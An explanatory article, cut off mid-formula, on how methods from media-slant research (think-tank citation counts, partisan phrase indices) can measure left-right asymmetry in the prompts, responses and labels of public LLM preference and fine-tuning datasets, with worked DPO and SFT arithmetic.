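# Measuring ideological asymmetry in preference and fine-tuning datasets with methods from media slant research

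## Preference data, fine-tuning data and the study of media slant

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to answer people from collections of examples. Some collections hold one answer to each question, for the model to imitate. Others hold two answers to each question, with a label on the one that a person or another model judged better. Many of these collections are public, and some of the questions concern taxes, abortion or guns, so it makes sense to ask whether a collection favours the political left or right. It might contain more text from one side, or its labels might approve one side's answers more often. Political scientists and economists asked a similar question about newspapers and television long before chatbots existed, and their methods are the obvious place to start.

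### From raw text to chosen and rejected answers

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model processes a huge amount of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released together with its training data, so outsiders can inspect the training from start to finish. Pretraining for these models used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. After this stage, a model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "Should my state raise its minimum wage?", it might produce an argument, five more questions, or the rest of a newspaper column.

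In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts, attach an example answer to each, and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. Suppose the example answer to a question about raising the minimum wage argues that a rise would help low-paid workers and that earlier rises cost few jobs. SFT makes the model more likely to give that answer and others like it. The example omits the opposing argument, that a higher minimum wage prices inexperienced workers out of jobs and puts financial pressure on small firms, so the model gets no direct signal about it.

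A preference pair contains both answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Say an annotator picked the answer in favour of the rise. Developers can feed that choice to a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. The usual assumption ties scores to choices like this:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(score of chosen − score of rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. If the answer supporting the rise scores 1.2 and the answer opposing it scores 0.2, the gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that an annotator picks the supporting one. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more frequent.

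Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and works on the chatbot's own probabilities. For each pair it minimises

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p_chosen / q_chosen) − log(p_rejected / q_rejected) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, q is the probability that a frozen copy from before this stage assigns to it, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls if the answer supporting the rise becomes more probable. It also falls if that answer's probability stays the same and the answer opposing the rise becomes less probable.

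The label "chosen" therefore means only that a response was preferred to the alternatives on offer. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on training from human feedback, that all the responses may be wrong. The Olmo developers found that fine-tuning one of their models further on answers from a strong outside model made its performance worse, but that pairing the same sort of answers with weaker ones and using DPO improved it.

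*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) tested how much correctness matters in preference data by training a model on pairs of maths answers in every combination of right and wrong. Correctness contributed to what the model learned but did not dominate it. The paper also cites earlier findings that DPO often works more by pushing the model away from rejected responses than by pulling it towards chosen ones. Political pairs may behave differently from maths pairs, but it would still be a mistake to judge a dataset's politics from the chosen responses alone.

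### Who supplies the prompts, the responses and the labels

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a preference dataset as the product of separate steps: obtaining a prompt, producing candidate responses, and labeling one of them as preferred. Different people or models can do each step, and the main public datasets divide the work quite differently.

In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, human labelers talked with a model and picked the better of two answers it offered. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, count 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, or nearly 1,500 each on average. The published file does not link choices to annotators.

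*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) drew on a much broader group of 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who held 8,011 live conversations with 21 models and rated the responses themselves. The project deliberately focused on controversial and value-laden subjects. The British and American portions include samples that match the census.

Zhang and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset, mostly at Meta. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers supplied some of the opening prompts, and the annotators wrote the rest and all the later ones. Annotators chose among four responses. For the opening turn, the researchers got three of these by instructing a model to write answers that represent diverse values, because independent samples had been too similar to reveal what people disagree about.

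LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is a public website where visitors enter any prompt, see answers from two models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Nobody recruits a balanced sample of visitors, and their tastes differ from those of hired labelers. Movva and colleagues found that the strongest pattern in Arena votes was a preference against refusals, whereas HH-RLHF labelers favoured answers that deflected unethical requests.

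The Tülu 3 mixture, also from the Allen Institute, used models instead of people to judge responses. Its prompts include real users' chatbot conversations from a collection called WildChat and synthetic prompts that models wrote in the voice of invented personas. According to Ettinger and colleagues, a pool of models generated the responses and OpenAI's GPT-4o compared them.

The Dolci datasets, which the same institute made for Olmo 3, go further in that direction. The SFT set for the ordinary chat model has about 2.15 million prompts. About 302,000 come from WildChat, and most of the others concern mathematics, code, puzzles and software tool use. The developers replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1. They also dropped examples with too many Chinese characters, or with Chinese political values in the written reasoning. The second criterion is a political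 filter, and the documentation covers it in part of one line.

The matching DPO set draws on about 260,000 prompts. In one part, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one, so the label depends only on the size of the model that wrote the response. In another part, a GPT model judged responses from several models, and the developers used the worst as the rejected response.

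All of this concerns published data. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and the companies behind the most popular chatbots rely on professional workforces for their preference data. A finding about HH-RLHF or Dolci is therefore evidence about a commercial chatbot only to the extent that the company's private data resemble the public data.

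### How media researchers began to count

For years, people argued about whether American news leans left by citing examples. Groseclose and Milyo (2005) criticized this approach in *A Measure of Media Bias*, giving the example of someone asking how CBS could be balanced when it had called a candidate's tax plan "wacky". They proposed a count that anyone could repeat, and others did the same. In *The Balanced US Press*, Puglisi and Snyder (2015) described a cottage industry of social scientists estimating the size and direction of media bias.

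Groseclose and Milyo counted how often news outlets cited think tanks and advocacy groups, and how often members of Congress cited the same groups in speeches. Each member already had a score, based on roll-call votes, on a scale from the liberal lobby Americans for Democratic Action, where a higher number means more liberal. If a newspaper cites one think tank twice as often as another, it gets the score of a legislator who would cite them in the same ratio. To handle many think tanks, the method uses a statistical model in which the probability that a legislator with score x cites group j is proportional to exp(a_j + b_j·x), where a_j is the group's general appeal and b_j is how its appeal changes as the speaker becomes more liberal. The model applies the same a_j and b_j to news outlets and finds the score that best fits each outlet's citations, without anyone having to decide whether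 a think tank is left-wing.

On this scale, the average voter scored about 50, the average Republican in Congress 16 and the average Democrat 84. The *New York Times* scored 73.7 and Fox News's *Special Report* 39.7. Eighteen of the twenty outlets scored to the left of the average voter. The *Wall Street Journal* was the most liberal at 85.1, though the count excluded its conservative editorial page.

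Nyhan (2012) objected in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?* that reporters and legislators cite think tanks for different reasons. A reporter may call the liberal Center on Budget and Policy Priorities because its analysts know the tax code, while the conservative Heritage Foundation puts great effort into reaching legislators. If that effort leads Congress to cite Heritage more than the press does, Groseclose and Milyo's method counts the difference as liberal media bias. They had tried to account for expertise by controlling for signs of a group's quality, such as staff with titles like "fellow" or "economist", and their results barely changed. Nyhan replied that several conservative groups had adopted these titles without doing the scholarship they imply.

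Nyhan is more convincing in this exchange, at least on the headline claim. Comparing news outlets with members of Congress requires an assumption that the citation counts cannot test. But a general difference between reporters and politicians would shift all outlets in roughly the same direction, so the ranking of outlets is more reliable than the conclusion that the press as a whole is left of the voter. Nyhan recommended starting instead from the index in Gentzkow and Shapiro's *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), which uses phrases typical of one party's politicians in place of think tanks.

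### Slant, stance and bias

People often use "slant" and "stance" interchangeably, but the words need separate meanings here. Slant is the degree to which a text's language or content resembles that of one political side. Stance is support for or opposition to a particular policy. A text can use one side's language while supporting the other side's position. For example, American Republicans prefer to call the estate tax the "death tax", so an answer that argues for keeping the "death tax" uses a phrase from the right to defend a position of the left. A phrase count would misclassify that answer's stance on the tax.

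A news story can be slanted even when its facts are accurate. Groseclose and Milyo cite a *New York Times* story reporting that the tax authority had increased its audits of the working poor and reduced its audits of people earning more than $100,000. They treat these facts as accurate but think a liberal is more likely to bring them up. The conservative *Washington Times* accurately reported that Congress had set aside $304,000 to restore opera houses, but left out how tiny a part of the federal budget that was.

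A claim of bias is incomplete without a stated reference point. Groseclose and Milyo used the centrist voter. They stressed that their measure had nothing to do with honesty or accuracy, and invited readers who disliked the word "bias" to substitute "slant". Gentzkow and Shapiro were more careful. Their index compares newspapers with one another, and they disclaim any comparison with true or unbiased reporting. Nyhan doubts that the political centre should be the reference point, since the facts may favour one side on some questions. The same doubt applies to a preference dataset. Showing that its chosen responses resemble Democratic speech more than Republican speech does not establish that the resemblance is a fault.

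### Why striking examples cannot establish asymmetry

Suppose that 2,000 pairs in a large preference dataset set a left-leaning response against a right-leaning one, and that annotators chose the left-leaning response in exactly half of them. A conservative critic could publish twenty genuine pairs, some of them outrageous, in which an annotator preferred the left-leaning response, and a progressive critic could publish twenty in which an annotator preferred the right-leaning one. Each would have selected 2% of the 1,000 pairs that support their case, from a dataset that is evenly split. Good faith doesn't prevent this kind of selection, because committed partisans tend to perceive neutral coverage as hostile to their own side. Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced* describes this effect as a standard prediction in the field.

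The twenty pairs lack a denominator, the full set from which they were drawn. The political scientist Tim Groeling faced a harder version of this problem with television news, where viewers can see the stories that ran but not the ones editors passed over. Scientific American reports that he solved it by studying presidential approval polls. The networks conducted their own, so he could compare all the polls they took with the ones they put on the evening news. CBS was 35% less likely to report a five-point drop in Bill Clinton's approval than a similar rise. For George W. Bush, it was 33% more likely to report the drop. Fox's *Special Report* showed the reverse pattern.

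Someone auditing a published dataset has one advantage over Groeling, because they can count everything in the file. But the file omits whatever the developers discarded. When a pipeline generates several responses and keeps only two, the discarded responses are equivalent to news stories that were never published.

Groeling's design also compared presidents of both parties. The single outrageous pair offers no such comparison, and its chosen response may have won for reasons unrelated to politics, such as length. Ettinger and colleagues found that chosen responses in their unfiltered data were often much longer than rejected ones. In a fifth of the pairs, the gap was more than about 540 tokens, or several paragraphs. They capped the difference at 100 tokens for the chat portion of the final dataset. Without the cap, a long progressive answer may beat a short conservative one only because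 it is longer. Separating the effects of length and politics also requires pairs in which the conservative answer is the longer one.

A count can also mislead, but other people can check it. Puglisi and Snyder report on VoxEU that John Gasper reran Groseclose and Milyo's analysis without one organisation, the National Taxpayers Union, and the liberal bias essentially disappeared. Members of Congress had cited that group 566 times, while the news outlets had cited it only 63 times.

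## Where ideological asymmetry can lie in a preference dataset

A preference dataset can acquire a political lean at several points. Its users may ask mostly left-leaning questions, the models that answer may lean left whatever the question is, or the labelers may favour left-leaning answers when they have a choice. These cases call for different measurements, because SFT and DPO respond to them differently. Movva and colleagues separate them by writing the probability of a prompt p, two responses r_A and r_B, and a label y as a product:

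Pr(p) × Pr(r_A, r_B | p) × Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p)

Ideological asymmetry in a preference dataset can lie in the distribution of prompts, the distribution of responses given a prompt, or the distribution of labels given a prompt and its responses.

Prompts can make a dataset lean even when the models answering them show no lean of their own. If 800 of 1,000 political prompts ask for a speech supporting a Democratic candidate, 200 ask for one supporting a Republican, and every response complies, left-leaning speeches outnumber right-leaning ones four to one. Prompts can also lean through their subjects, with many questions about climate change and few about border security. Responses lean if both answers to a neutral question about rent control recommend it. A label can record a preference about rent control only if one answer recommends it and the other advises against it.

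Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's "measurable preferences", which are the ways its paired responses differ, from its "expressed preferences", which are the differences that predict which response annotators prefer. If both responses to every abortion prompt support legal abortion, the labels can't show whether annotators prefer that position, however strongly they feel about the issue.

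### Content asymmetry, contrast pairs and label asymmetry

Suppose coders have marked every response as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither, which is a hard task in itself. Three numbers then describe the politics of the dataset:

content asymmetry = (L − R) / (L + R)

contrast share = C / N

label asymmetry = W / C − 0.5

L and R are the numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning responses, and N is the number of political pairs. C is the number of contrast pairs, which have one left-leaning and one right-leaning response, and W is the number of contrast pairs in which the left-leaning response is chosen. Positive asymmetries indicate a left lean. Zero indicates an even count, which may or may not be the right target.

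Comparisons with neutral responses can also favour one side. Suppose neutral responses beat left-leaning ones 60% of the time and right-leaning ones 75% of the time, and no left-leaning response is compared with a right-leaning one. C is then zero, but the labels still favour the left. Under the usual reward-model assumption, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Neutral responses have odds of 1.5 to 1 of beating left-leaning ones and 3 to 1 of beating right-leaning ones, so left-leaning responses have odds of 2 to 1 of beating right-leaning ones, a 67% win rate. An audit that drops every pair with a neutral response would miss this.

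### Two invented datasets

Both of these datasets contain 1,000 political pairs and no neutral responses.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with two left-leaning responses | 700 | 0 |
| Pairs with two right-leaning responses | 100 | 0 |
| Contrast pairs | 200 | 1,000 |
| Contrast pairs in which the left response won | 100 | 700 |
| Content asymmetry | +0.6 | 0 |
| Contrast share | 20% | 100% |
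| Label asymmetry | 0 | +20 points |
| Left-leaning share of chosen responses | 80% | 70% |
| Left-leaning share of rejected responses | 80% | 30% |

A has four times as much left-leaning text as right-leaning text, but its labels are even. B has even text and uneven labels.

SFT on the chosen responses trains a model to reproduce each kind of response about as often as it occurs among them. If the prompts are all of the same kind, a model trained on A will give left-leaning answers about 80% of the time, and a model trained on B about 70% of the time. SFT therefore produces a stronger lean from A, even though A's labels are perfectly even.

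DPO gives a different result. Let s be the amount by which training has raised left-leaning answers relative to right-leaning ones, measured on the scale inside the DPO loss (β times the change in log probability). In a pair with two left-leaning responses, s cancels, so the pair has no effect on the balance between the sides. A contrast pair contributes −log σ(s) if the left response won and −log σ(−s) if the right response won. In A these pull equally hard, the best value of s is zero, and the model keeps whatever balance it had before. In B the average loss is

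−0.7 log σ(s) − 0.3 log σ(−s)

and it is lowest where σ(s) = 0.7. The odds of a left-leaning answer are then (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β) times what they were. With β = 1, a model that began evenly split would end at 70% left-leaning. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds would be about 4,800 to 1. Real training stops long before it reaches that point, but the calculation shows that DPO need not settle at the 70% in the labels.

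Developers usually run SFT before DPO, so they could use A's chosen responses to make a model 80% left-leaning and then run DPO on A's pairs. DPO would leave it at 80%.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general result. At the optimum, a response's probability is proportional to its original probability times (frequency among chosen responses / frequency among rejected responses)^(1/β). For A, the ratio is 1 on both sides and nothing changes, as before. For B, the formula would multiply the left's odds by 5.4 at β = 1, while the direct calculation gives 2.3. The two differ because the derivation assumes that chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, but in B a left-leaning chosen response always comes with a right-leaning rejected one. An auditor therefore has to examine the responses in their pairs, not just compare the chosen column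 with the rejected column.

Comparing the columns is still useful as a summary. When every response is left or right, the left's share of chosen responses minus its share of rejected ones equals the contrast share times twice the label asymmetry. This difference is 0 for A and 0.4 for B. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the same product in a toolkit for measuring which traits human feedback rewards. It multiplies a trait's "relevance", the fraction of pairs in which one response shows more of it, by its agreement with the labels beyond chance, and calls the result "strength". The strongest trait it found in votes from Chatbot Arena was more structured formatting, at 0.17, so B's 0.4 would be a very large effect. But it is better to report the contrast share and the label asymmetry separately, because a strength of 0.2 could mean that the left won every contrast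 pair in a dataset where only a fifth of the pairs were contrast pairs, or that it won 60% in a dataset made up entirely of them.

### How far the arithmetic holds in real training

The calculation treats all left-leaning answers as interchangeable. A formatting experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is a fair first approximation. Before training, a small Llama model averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, and the model made almost every word a heading. When both responses had three headings, the average rose only to 6.1.

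Pairs with equal headings correspond to the 800 same-side pairs in A, and pairs with a consistent difference correspond to contrast pairs. Political leaning is less clear-cut than a count of headings, and in B the difference points left in only 70% of pairs, so we should not expect a jump of that size. But the mechanism is general. In each DPO step, whatever the chosen and rejected responses have in common tends to cancel. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki, 2026) identifies this cancellation as one reason DPO changes relatively few of a model's parameters.

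Any other difference between the responses doesn't cancel, even if nobody meant to label it. The maths pairs in *Decomposing the Delta* improved the model slightly even when a wrong answer had beaten a right one, presumably because the responses also differed in the quality of their reasoning. A's 700 left-left pairs could contain a similar unlabelled difference. If the chosen response was usually mildly progressive and the rejected one strident, DPO would make the model milder, and the reverse would make it more strident. All three measures would be the same either way. Scoring responses on a scale, instead of sorting them into left and right, would detect the difference.

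Developers can also turn content asymmetry into label asymmetry without asking anyone to judge politics. Suppose they keep A's chosen responses, discard the rejected ones, and draw new rejected responses from a model that is evenly split. On average, 400 pairs will now have a left-leaning response beating a right-leaning one, and 100 will have the reverse. Left-leaning responses win 80% of the contrast pairs, and DPO with β = 1 makes the model 80% left-leaning, as SFT would. Pan and colleagues prove more generally that with β = 1 and rejected responses from the starting model, the DPO optimum is the distribution of the chosen responses. The same could happen in the part of Olmo 3's preference data where a large model wrote every chosen response and a small one wrote every rejected response. If the large model leans further left than the small one, the labels will lean left too.

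### Contrast pairs may be scarce

Dataset B is unrealistic in an important way, because responses from the same model or from different models rarely differ so neatly. Zhang and colleagues measured this with two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from secular-rational to traditional values, and the other from self-expression to survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security. They gave everyday prompts to 21 models and drew four responses at a time, as a typical preference interface would. Averaged across models, only 15% of the sets contained a response that leaned traditional, and 30% contained one that leaned towards survival values. In their survey of 15,000 people in five countries, many preferred such responses.

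They then tested whether training could make up for the gap. Using PRISM's prompts, they replaced the original labels with those of a GPT-4o judge that always picked the response closer to a given value, such as traditional values, which made the labels about as one-sided as possible. With PRISM's original responses from 21 models, SFT and DPO barely increased how often models expressed the target value, and win rates against the untrained model were close to chance. When all the candidate responses came from one model instructed to represent diverse values, win rates rose to around 70–90%.

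These scales correlate with political divides but aren't the same as left and right. The experiment is still a strong reason to report the contrast share next to any label asymmetry. It also limits what one can infer from the headings experiment. A difference of one heading was enough there, but every pair differed cleanly in the same way. Two secular answers, one marginally less secular, probably give a much noisier signal.

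Scarcity also makes label asymmetry hard to estimate. With 200 contrast pairs and a win rate near one half, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.069

or about 7 percentage points either way. A's even split is therefore compatible with an underlying win rate anywhere from 43% to 57%. For B, with 1,000 contrast pairs, the margin is about 3 points, and its 70% is clearly not chance. Getting the margin down to 3 points in a dataset like A would take more than 5,000 political pairs, because only a fifth of them would be contrast pairs.

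A 7-point margin of error is too small if a few people supplied most of the labels. Suppose 20 annotators labelled ten contrast pairs each, and two labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The 200 pairs then carry about as much information as 105 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 9.5 points. Researchers can't make this correction for HH-RLHF, because its published file doesn't identify the annotators.

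Careless labelling can also distort measurements of asymmetry. If the left would win 70% of considered judgements but a fifth of the labels are random, the observed rate drops to 66%. Random noise like this can hide asymmetry but can't create it. However, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that inconsistency in two human feedback datasets was systematic and directional. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It would be sensible to compute label asymmetry with and without such annotators wherever the dataset identifies them.

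### Searching for preferences without naming them first

All the measures so far require someone to decide in advance that the left-right distinction matters. Movva and colleagues instead built a method that finds the differences by itself. They applied it to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems.

They first convert each response to an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A feature is positive if response A has more of it and negative if response B does. The network is trained without the labels, so the features describe only how the responses differ.

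The features start out as numbers without descriptions. To describe a feature, the researchers show a language model five pairs in which the feature is strongly active and ask what distinguishes the responses. They repeat this with different examples to get five candidate descriptions. For each candidate, a second model judges which response fits the description better in 300 other pairs. The description's "fidelity" is the correlation between those judgements and the feature's actual values. The researchers keep only the best candidate, and only if its correlation is statistically significant after correcting for testing many features.

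Only then do the labels come in. For each feature, a logistic regression estimates

Pr(A is chosen) = σ(α + β_j × feature_j + γ × length difference)

β_j is a regression coefficient, unrelated to the β in DPO. The researchers report each result as the average difference in predicted win rate between a response with more of the feature and an equally long one with less.

The method's features predicted labels with a score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model that read the full text scored 0.766. The gap was small for LMArena and large for HH-RLHF, where the features recovered only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Some Community Alignment annotators had explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for random inactive features. Three outside machine learning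 researchers rated 47 predictive features and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful.

This is good evidence that the method finds real patterns, but nobody checked the political features separately. The average fidelity before filtering was only 0.33, so a short description may fit its feature loosely. In PRISM, a feature described as a neutral, impersonal tone that avoids first-person opinions has an estimated effect of +5 points, while another described as avoiding personal opinions in a neutral, informational tone has an estimated effect of −8 points. The two features must differ in some way that their descriptions don't capture.

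### Political features in PRISM

PRISM participants favoured responses that discussed abortion substantively (+11 points) and responses with a neutral tone and no partisan language (+9). They disliked responses that asserted definitive opinions (−8), but disliked refusals to express opinions on controversial topics even more (−14). A lack of substantive information on Israel and Palestine had an estimated effect of −18, though only 2% of pairs had this feature.

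None of these features distinguishes left from right. The abortion result would look the same if the winning answers were all pro-choice, all pro-life or evenly mixed, so we can't tell from these numbers whether PRISM's labels have a large left-right asymmetry or none at all. Perhaps the 21 models that wrote PRISM's responses differed more in whether they would discuss abortion than in what they said about it, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that models tend to express similar values. It's also possible that 32 features are too few for one of them to capture a left-right difference when political pairs are a minority. Counting contrast pairs directly would settle which explanation is right.

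### The sustainability result in Community Alignment

Community Alignment has features that look much more partisan and, taken alone, could suggest a conservative tilt. Emphasizing environmental sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points, one of the largest effects in the dataset. Responses that promote traditional, cautious choices and respect for authority gain 17 points, and those that leave out social justice, environmental and AI themes gain 5.

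Movva and colleagues think the sustainability result is mostly about relevance, and their examples are persuasive. When a user asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, the losing response opens by arguing that sustainability should come first in fashion. A beginner who wants to build a website gets a warning about the environmental impact of an online presence. These answers probably result from the instruction to represent diverse values, which will sometimes lead a model to force a value into questions where it is irrelevant. Hostility to environmentalism is also unlikely to be the main cause of the result, because three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

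Responses that offer cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details lose 25 points, which also supports this reading. Annotators were probably punishing answers that moralised when they should have helped. If they had been rewarding conservative values, one might expect spiritual content to do better.

Relevance can't fully explain the penalty for sustainability, however. Movva and colleagues tested whether the size of each effect depended on who the annotator was, and found that this penalty differed significantly between political groups and between countries. It would be odd for the penalty to vary with politics if irrelevance alone explained it. Their test shows that the groups differ, but not which one penalises the topic more. Their estimates of the average effect and its spread imply that about 10% of annotators would have favoured sustainability responses.

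So the annotators' motive was probably not mainly ideological, but the effect on a model could be. A reward model has no access to motives, so if it learns to penalize mentions of sustainability, it may do so even when the question is about energy policy or buying a car, where the topic is relevant. Movva and colleagues warn about this. One can test for it by splitting the pairs by whether the environment is relevant to the prompt and computing the win rate in each group. If the penalty appeared only for prompts about outfits and websites, it would reflect a preference for staying on topic. It would count as label asymmetry in the ordinary political sense if it persisted for energy policy and the responses were otherwise comparable.

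### Inverse Constitutional AI

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) proposed an earlier way to describe a preference dataset without choosing the attributes first. Constitutional AI trains a model with feedback based on written principles, whereas this method infers principles from the feedback. A language model reads individual pairs with their labels and suggests rules that would explain each choice. The algorithm groups similar rules, keeps one from each group, and has a model apply each remaining rule across the dataset. The rules that reproduce the most labels form the "constitution".

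Its results on neutrality agree with the PRISM findings. Where it applied, a rule favouring neutrality over information picked the winner in 58% of PRISM pairs but only 41% of Chatbot Arena pairs. The authors caution that several different constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and that a rule can match the labels even if no annotator had it in mind. Another worry for a political audit is that the rules depend on what the model proposing them treats as a political reason.

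When Movva and colleagues compared the methods on five datasets, 43 of the top 50 features from their own method significantly predicted labels, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI, which also missed the sustainability penalty. They were testing their own method, but the difference is plausible because Inverse Constitutional AI tends to produce broad rules, such as answering the question directly. Both methods are better suited to generating hypotheses about left-right asymmetry than to establishing that it exists.

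### Changing the labels

An auditor who finds an unwanted preference may be able to correct it by editing labels. Movva and colleagues tried this on LMArena, where voters disliked refusals, even of toxic requests. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. On a safety test where guessing would score 25%, a reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%, and the one trained on the edited votes scored 46.2%. Its performance on other subjects, including maths and following instructions, didn't suffer.

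The experiment concerned safety, but the same edit would work on the labels in B. Swapping 200 of the 700 pairs that the left won would leave each side with 500 wins. The edit would achieve little in A, since swapping the responses in a left-left pair replaces one left-leaning chosen response with another. Even if the right won all 200 of A's contrast pairs, 70% of A's chosen responses would still lean left, and DPO would push the model strongly to the right. Developers would have to add or remove responses to balance A's text.

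## How a phrase-based slant index is built

Counting left-leaning and right-leaning responses requires a way to tell them apart. Gentzkow and Shapiro found phrases that one party in Congress used much more than the other and estimated how closely each phrase tracked a legislator's politics. They then scored 433 American newspapers by how often their news coverage used the same phrases. Taking the phrases from politicians makes it harder for critics to blame the result on coders or on a list of partisan expressions written by hand. The method assumes, as Gentzkow and Shapiro explain in a 2007 draft, that people with a political agenda tend to choose language that persuades listeners to support it.

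Their main example is the federal tax on inherited wealth, which its opponents named the "death tax". A Republican staffer said the party trained its members to use that name because "estate tax" sounds like a tax on the wealthy, while "death tax" sounds like a tax on everyone.

### Choosing 1,000 phrases

Gentzkow and Shapiro started with the 2005 Congressional Record, the official transcript of debates in the House and Senate. A script identified each speaker and kept the floor speeches, leaving out block quotations, inserted documents and remarks by officers such as the Clerk. It deleted very common words and reduced the rest to their roots, so that "war on terror", "war against terror" and "wars on terror" all became "war terror". Then it counted every two-word and three-word phrase. The researchers left out single words because most occur in too many contexts to reveal much about politics,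 and longer phrases because they added little precision.

This produced millions of phrases, too many to look up in newspaper archives. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore first filtered the phrases by how often they appeared in newspaper headlines from 2000 to 2005. They kept two-word phrases that appeared in 200 to 15,000 headlines and three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 1,000. They also dropped any phrase that appeared in the full text of more than 400,000 documents. The lower limits remove procedural language such as "yield the remainder of my time", which the majority party uses a lot in Congress and newspapers almost never print. The upper limits remove everyday phrases such as "third quarter". Gentzkow and Shapiro concede that the cutoffs are arbitrary, but the results seem to depend little on them. In their *Supplement to "What Drives Media Slant?"* (2010), tighter cutoffs moved the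 average newspaper's score only from 0.473 to 0.482 and left the main findings intact.

The second filter looks for a difference between the parties. For each phrase p of length l (two or three words), they computed

χ²_pl = (f_plr × f_~pld − f_pld × f_~plr)² / [(f_plr + f_pld)(f_plr + f_~plr)(f_pld + f_~pld)(f_~plr + f_~pld)]

Here f_plr is the number of times Republicans used the phrase and f_pld is the number of times Democrats did. f_~plr and f_~pld are the corresponding counts for all other phrases of the same length. The final list consists of the 500 two-word phrases and 500 three-word phrases with the highest values.

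In 2005 the two names for the inheritance tax had these counts:

| | Republicans | Democrats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "death tax" | 365 | 35 | 400 |
| "estate tax" | 46 | 195 | 241 |
| Total | 411 | 230 | 641 |

Suppose these two phrases were the whole vocabulary. The formula for "death tax" would then give

(365 × 195 − 35 × 46)² / (400 × 411 × 230 × 241) ≈ 0.53

The textbook definition of Pearson's χ² statistic also multiplies by the total count, which gives 0.53 × 641 ≈ 340, a very large value for a table of this size. The published formula omits this factor, but the omission doesn't affect which phrases make the list. The total is the number of times the two parties together used any phrase of a given length, so it is the same for every two-word phrase, and multiplying by it doesn't change their order. Three-word phrases have a different total, but they are ranked separately.

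In the real data, each phrase is a tiny part of the vocabulary. If the parties also speak about equally, the textbook statistic is close to (R − D)² / (R + D), where R and D are the numbers of Republican and Democratic uses of the phrase. This comes to about 272 for "death tax" and 92 for "estate tax". A phrase that one Republican used once and no Democrat used would score only 1, although its ratio of Republican to Democratic uses is infinite. The statistic therefore favours phrases that are common and used much more by one party. "Death tax" ranks third among Republican two-word phrases, whereas "estate tax" is not among the 75 most Democratic ones listed in the supplement.

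Many of the top phrases look like deliberate choices of wording. In 2005 the Republican consultant Frank Luntz advised candidates to say "personal accounts" instead of "private accounts" when discussing President Bush's plan for Social Security, the public pension system. "Personal accounts" is on the Republican list, and "private accounts" is the most Democratic two-word phrase. Oddly, "hate crimes legislation" is the second most Republican three-word phrase, ahead of any phrase about taxes. Since the statistic pools all of a party's speeches, a few members who often return to one subject can put its phrases on the list, which may explain this entry. Some procedural phrases also passed the headline filter, such as "witnesses may testify".

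### From phrases to a score

The selection step uses only a speaker's party, but the scoring step needs to distinguish a moderate Republican from a very conservative one. Gentzkow and Shapiro use y_c, George W. Bush's share of the two-party vote in 2004 in the district or state that legislator c represents. They also compute f̃_pc, the share of phrase p in that legislator's total use of the 1,000 phrases. For each phrase they then fit a straight line across legislators, of whom there are 529 in the version of the data that Taddy (2010), in *Multinomial Inverse Regression for Text Analysis*, describes:

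f̃_pc = a_p + b_p × y_c + error

The intercept a_p is the share the line predicts for a legislator whose constituency gave Bush no votes. The slope b_p is positive if the phrase makes up a larger share of speech by legislators from more Republican constituencies, and negative if it makes up a smaller share. Each legislator counts once in this regression, so a phrase that is on the list because one or two talkative members used it will often get only a small slope.

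A newspaper has phrase shares too, f̃_pn, but no known y. The second regression estimates it. Each of the 1,000 phrases is now one observation, and the regression relates (f̃_pn − a_p) to b_p with a line through the origin. The slope of that line is the newspaper's score:

ŷ_n = Σ_p b_p (f̃_pn − a_p) / Σ_p b_p²

In the 2007 draft, Gentzkow and Shapiro reach the same formula from another direction. A legislator at y would be expected to use phrase p with share a_p + b_p × y. The score is the value of y that minimises

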